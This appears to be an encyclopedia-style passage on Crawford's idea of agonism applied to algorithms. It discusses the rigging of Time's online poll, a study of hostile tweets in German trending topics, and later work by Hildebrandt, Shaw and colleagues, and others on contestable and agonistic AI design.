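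*Time* said that its technical team had stopped several attempts to hack the vote, but did not mention the message. Crawford describes a contest with "a clear winner" and says it happened again in 2012, when 4chan users put the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un first in *Time*'s reader poll for Person of the Year. This time the magazine admitted that forum members had manipulated the poll, but again did not mention that the initials of the leading names spelled "KJU GAS CHAMBERS".

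Whether any of this was agonistic depends on what the rules of the poll were for. In her seventh scene, Crawford quotes the political theorist David Howarth on the need for opponents to accept "the common rules of the game", yet she also expects people to keep gaming systems indefinitely. The two are compatible only if gaming stays within rules that everyone accepts. A publisher who gives away books that Amazon counts as sales has exploited a rule. But the 4chan members got round the voting limits, used a secret code they had extracted from the site and made other people vote against their own wishes. Because *Time* had to treat their votes as if they came from ordinary readers, those readers lost most of their influence. The organiser told Music Machinery that it could take 4,500 votes a minute to keep the boxer Manny Pacquiao "in his place".

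The hackers do have a defence, because *Time*'s poll never gave each person an equal say. A program that obeyed the 13-second limit could still have cast more than 6,600 votes a day for one candidate. The magazine remarked that doubting the results of an internet poll was "kind of the point", and Poole thought it had enjoyed the publicity. *Time's hacked poll*, a post on the blog kottke.org, took the magazine's side, suggesting that its staff knew about the manipulation and knew they could not stop so many determined people. According to this defence, the prank was satire that exposed a worthless measure of influence, and it did reveal a ranking rule that ordinary voters did not know.

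But satire can serve democracy without being agonistic. The organiser gave the members' motive as "the lulz", internet slang for laughs at someone's expense, and they were not defending a different idea of equality or of what influence means. Their success also gave other voters no new choice, since a dozen people now fixed the order of the first 21 places. In a real election, opponents need to trust that if they lose, they can still win later, and stuffing the ballot box destroys that trust. The poll mattered so little that rigging it did little harm, which also makes it a poor model for contests in which the result counts.

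### Hostility in trending topics

Three cases cannot show how often people online treat their opponents as legitimate. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) measured something close to this, using the kind of trending list that Gillespie gave as an example of a calculated public. From April 2021 to July 2023, they recorded Germany's trending topics every 15 minutes, kept the five that appeared most often each day, and collected more than 17 million German-language tweets about them.

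They divided the tweets into three groups. A tweet "antagonizes" if it presents its target as an enemy or threat, or demeans the target with insults or ridicule. It "criticises" if it objects to the target's actions or ideas without antagonizing it. All other tweets form the third group. The two researchers labelled 1,000 tweets separately, disagreed on 256 and settled these by discussion. They then had a language model classify the whole collection, and used their own labels to correct the totals for the model's mistakes.

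Pournaki and Olbrich estimate that 32.7 per cent of the tweets antagonised someone and 21.1 per cent criticised someone, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Of the tweets from right-leaning accounts, 48.8 per cent were antagonising, compared with 28.4 per cent of those from left-leaning accounts. They suggest that this gap may partly reflect the fact that the right was in opposition for most of the period.

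For four of the months, Pournaki and Olbrich could compare trending topics with a random sample of German tweets. On average, 32.5 per cent of the trending tweets were antagonizing and 20.2 per cent were critical, against 18.2 and 12.0 per cent of the random ones. Among tweets that opposed somebody, about 62 per cent were antagonizing in trending topics and about 60 per cent in the random sample. This suggests that trending topics contained more conflict of much the same kind, rather than that the trending list favoured hostility. Pournaki and Olbrich likewise think the difference probably arises because trending topics concentrate political disputes, while a random sample includes a lot of everyday chat.

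Critical tweets received 2.18 times as many retweets as tweets that opposed nobody, while antagonizing tweets received 1.62 times as many. The researchers could not separate what users chose to share from what Twitter's algorithms showed them, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to these differences.

Pournaki and Olbrich warn that their categories do not correspond directly to Mouffe's. Two groups can be enemies in her sense without showing it in any particular tweet. Her agonism can also be passionate and harsh, so the "criticism" category covers only part of it. A tweet that ridicules a minister counts as antagonizing in this study, even if its author accepts the minister's right to hold office.

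## How later researchers have used the article

Among the researchers who cite Crawford's 2016 article, a legal scholar and a team of computer scientists returned to the design of the algorithmic system itself, which Crawford had moved away from. A group of media scholars focused, as she did, on the people around the system, and wrote about activists who use algorithms as political tools. Some other authors who write about agonism and algorithms take the idea directly from Mouffe and don't cite the article.

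### Choosing what a machine learns

The legal scholar Hildebrandt answers Crawford's title question in a footnote to *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). She writes that people can design algorithms in agonistic ways, but that it is not obvious that a machine's decisions can themselves be agonistic.

Hildebrandt's proposal starts from how machine learning works. A program learns when its score on some task improves with experience, so somebody has to choose the task, the data and the score. Different choices produce different models of the same person. Hildebrandt would require companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore and enable other ways of modelling the people concerned. She calls this "agonistic machine learning", partly because security researchers were already using "adversarial machine learning" for their work on attacks.

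One of her examples is a program trained on patient records to identify pneumonia patients at low risk. It treated asthma as a sign of low risk, which doctors immediately saw was wrong. Hospitals routinely admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, which may be why they did well. The example is a good argument for letting outsiders examine a model, but evidence settled the question, as it did when Reddit users accused the wrong man.

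The argument over COMPAS, software that helps American courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closer to what Mouffe means by a political dispute. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high risk more often than white people. An invented example shows why better data may not end the argument. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group as high risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. Its flags are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the first group (10 of 50) and only 5 per cent of the second (4 of 80).

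Both sides in this argument can appeal to equality, and a court cannot use more data to decide which kind of equality matters more. Hildebrandt mentions that ideas of fairness can conflict but does not pursue the issue. The "methodological heart" of her proposal is a recommendation that researchers publicly register their data, models and measures before testing a hypothesis. Registration would stop a company from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results, but it would not give defendants a say in the choice. Hildebrandt does want the people who bear the consequences to be heard, and she relies largely on European data protection law to achieve this, since it lets people challenge some fully automated decisions.

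### An image generator with competing interpretations

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) built working software based on agonism. They were responding to Google's embarrassment in early 2024, when its Gemini model added racial diversity to pictures where it was historically inaccurate, including pictures of Nazi soldiers. Shaw and colleagues objected that Google had imposed its own standard of diversity without involving users. They also disliked the usual alternative, a program that draws whatever the user has in mind without challenging the user's assumptions.

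Some later researchers quote Crawford's question about what might happen "if we brought a model of agonism to understanding algorithms" and treat it as advice about design. They also credit her with a phrase about giving more people the "resources" to take part in "dissensus", which comes from her summary of DiSalvo's *Adversarial Design*.

Their program looks for disagreement in Wikipedia. When a user types a prompt, a language model picks out the main subject, and the program searches for 50 related articles. The model discards the less relevant ones, leaving 40, and the program gives each a controversy score:

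controversy = total number of edits / number of different editors

The formula divides an article's number of edits by its number of editors, so an article with 1,000 edits scores 10 if 100 people made them and 2 if 500 people did. It relies on an earlier finding that controversial articles tend to have many edits but relatively few editors, as expected when the same people keep undoing each other's work. The score is a rough guide, because an article that one person edits 300 times scores 300 even if nobody disagrees about it.

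The program keeps the 20 highest-scoring articles. The language model then predicts five ways an "average person" would picture the subject, reads parts of each article and writes descriptions that challenge those pictures. Each description comes with a source and a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...". The user has to open a justification and wait three seconds before accepting the description, and can edit the description before the program draws anything.

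Shaw and colleagues tested the program on 29 students at one American university. Each student chose a subject, such as "a gun owner" or "World War II", and made a collage of ten images using a basic generator that simply followed the prompt. The students then tried to improve their collages with three other interfaces, in varying order. One was the agonistic program. Another rewrote prompts to specify people's descent and gender, as Gemini reportedly had, and the third suggested more detailed prompts likely to produce attractive pictures.

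The researchers recorded what the students said as they worked and classified their reasons for adding each image. According to the paper's introduction, 21 per cent of the images added with the agonistic interface expanded the student's original intention, compared with 8 per cent for the interface that suggested prompts, 7 per cent for the one that added diversity and 3 per cent for the basic generator. The detailed results give slightly lower figures of 19, 6, 5 and 2 per cent. The agonistic interface is well ahead in both sets of figures, but the numbers of images are small. Students added an average of 3.1 images with it, or about 90 in all, so 19 per cent is about 17 images. Only three or four images made a student see an error in the original idea or change it substantially.

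The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each interface made them rethink their mental picture. The agonistic interface averaged 2.97, close to "somewhat", and the others averaged between 1.48 and 2.03. One student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and imagined white men around a table. The program offered Haiti's declaration, and the student realised that many countries have one. Another student, working on "an Arab person", at first wanted to include a Sudanese Arab but rejected the picture because it felt unfamiliar.

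The most useful result for designers is that students cited diversity as a reason for 45 per cent of the images they added with the agonistic interface, but for only 24 per cent with the interface that inserted diversity automatically. Many found the automatic version inaccurate or insincere, and they liked having a source that explained why an image looked the way it did.

The experiment cannot show whether disagreement itself made the difference. The agonistic interface told users that they might be assuming something, gave them a reason to think again and made them pause to read it. A program that offered surprising but uncontroversial facts in the same way might have had as much effect. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and a wish to please the interviewer may have influenced the answers.

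They call reflection a critical part of agonistic pluralism, but it is at least as important to the deliberative democrats Mouffe opposes, who hope that people will hear other points of view and revise their own. The study measured roughly that. Agonism needs adversaries, and no student in the study had one. The program offers a choice between clearly different interpretations, which Amazon's list of recommended books did only by accident. But each student chose alone, and a language model had selected which assumptions to challenge.

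### Activists with algorithms of their own

Heemsbergen, Treré and Pereira (2022), in *Introduction to Algorithmic Antagonisms*, are more interested in what activists can do with algorithms than in how companies should design them. They cite Crawford for the idea that conflict can bring hidden opponents into view. Their opening example is the British school students who chanted against "the algorithm" in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of COVID-19 and the official system for estimating marks favoured pupils at private schools.

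Their own examples are people who use code to fight back. The creators of All the Music opposed copyright rules that they thought restricted songwriters, so they generated every melody possible within set limits and gave up their rights to the results. Zoom Escaper adds the sound of a crying baby or a bad connection to a user's video call, so that colleagues will want the user to leave. DoNotPay automates small legal and consumer disputes, and one of its services searched for a cheaper flight during the 24 hours in which an American customer could still cancel a ticket.

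Despite their title, Heemsbergen and colleagues say they want conflict that creates "adversaries not enemies". All the Music comes closest to this, because its creators dispute what ownership of a melody should mean. A DoNotPay customer who gets a cheaper flight may not dispute anything about how airlines set prices. Heemsbergen and colleagues also have doubts about DoNotPay, which had become a venture-funded subscription service valued at $210 million. They conclude that it shows "a collection of practices that form politics, not a political disruption". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

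A study of Chinese food delivery riders in the same special issue offers a better example of people organising against a ranking. The platforms rank riders and make them compete, but hundreds of riders used private WeChat groups to share ways of getting round the system. Through these groups, riders whom the platforms had sorted into a calculated public formed a networked public with an opponent they could identify.

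### Works that start from Mouffe

Crooks and Currie (2021), in *Numbers will not save us*, draw on Mouffe and DiSalvo, without citing Crawford, to describe how community organisers in Los Angeles use data. Officials often ask poor and minority communities to prove harms that the authorities already know about, and collecting the proof takes time away from organising. Crooks and Currie argue that organisers can avoid this by using data to rally people against an opponent instead of trying to persuade officials. The Youth Justice Coalition, for example, published a list of people killed by police that combined dates and addresses with quotations from relatives and witnesses.

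The organisers have a clear opponent, which most of Crawford's examples lack. But Crooks and Currie distinguish less carefully than Mouffe between the ways opponents can treat each other. They say right-wing populists who mobilise against enemies such as immigrants practise "a very extreme form of agonistic politics". If those populists deny immigrants a legitimate place in politics, Mouffe would call their politics antagonistic.

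Marijn Sax, who does not cite Crawford either, applies the distinction to news recommenders in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*. A recommender that showed readers more provocative articles might include voices that calmer coverage leaves out, but it might also teach readers to see their opponents as enemies. Sax considers a system that would estimate how much provocation each reader can take before this happens. He admits that nobody can yet build one reliably, and he worries that the search for better measures encourages companies to collect more data about readers and so gain more power over them.

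The Dutch study *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) used Mouffe's theory to help designers of public services. The researchers wanted systems to be "contestable", meaning that the people affected can dispute decisions and the operators have to respond. Their "Agonistic Arena" is a metaphor meant to make designers think of a public AI system as a place for such disputes. They also identified two competing metaphors in discussions of public AI, the Black Box and the Sovereign. They put the Arena into an infographic and tried it in five workshops with 18 practitioners, who redesigned existing systems and produced ten concepts. The workshops tested whether the Arena helps people think of ways to dispute decisions, but not whether those ways would work, since nobody had yet used the concepts to challenge a real decision.

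### When the owner runs the dispute

Most of these proposals leave a system's owner in charge of disputes about it. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that operators use complaints to keep improving their systems. This is sensible management, but it can reduce opposition to a system to advice on improving it. Suppose a city uses cameras to issue parking fines. If a driver shows that a camera misread a number plate, the city will probably welcome the correction. But an appeals form for fines is no use to someone who thinks the city should not scan every street, because that is a political disagreement.

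Ownership alone does not rule out agonism. The state runs the courts in which citizens sue it, but judges are independent and voters can replace the people who make the laws. Residents have some of the same protection against a city's parking system, because they can elect a council that promises to remove the cameras. Facebook's users cannot vote out its management. An appeal that the company judges by its own rules may still save someone's post, but it fails Tully's test because users have no say in those rules. Sax adds that, in practice, outsiders cannot contest a decision if they do not know who inside the organisation made it.

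*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes Turkopticon, a website independent of Amazon for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, gave workers no way to share information about those who hired them. Turkopticon let them report bad employers to each other and organise for better jobs. Amazon could not decide which complaints they could discuss there, though the site gave them no control over Amazon's rules.

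### Crawford after 2016

Murray-Rust and colleagues take much of their argument about transparency from *Seeing without knowing*, in which Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. One is that exposing a wrong achieves little if nobody can make the people responsible answer for it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, institutions and machines instead of only the code. Crawford had given similar advice in her article on agonism, but by the later paper her main question had shifted from who may oppose whom to how to hold such a system accountable.

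Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) moves further from Mouffe. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and argues that AI depends on extracting minerals, labour and data for the benefit of those who already have power. The 2016 article discussed Amazon as a list of books with a hidden contest behind it, while the book discusses it as an employer that measures how fast people work. In the warehouse, Crawford sees a screen where workers complain about their schedules and managers reply with variations on "We value your feedback". The workers can disagree with the company in public, as she had once wanted users of Facebook and YouTube to do, but this gives them no power over their hours.

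The book still covers political conflict, including protests by East African warehouse workers in Minnesota over their working conditions. But Crawford no longer puts much hope in opening AI systems to wider participation. She compares democratising AI to democratising weapons manufacturing for the sake of peace. She also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's warning that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house", which Crooks and Currie use to open their article. She calls instead for a politics of refusal, in which people ask whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose.

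Mouffe has criticised radicals who want to withdraw from existing institutions, and urges them to fight for control within them. But people can refuse a technology without withdrawing from institutions. Those who want to ban police use of facial recognition can campaign for a law against it, and their opponents can campaign to repeal the law. That would be an agonistic conflict about an algorithm, and neither side would need the algorithm's owner to provide a place for it.
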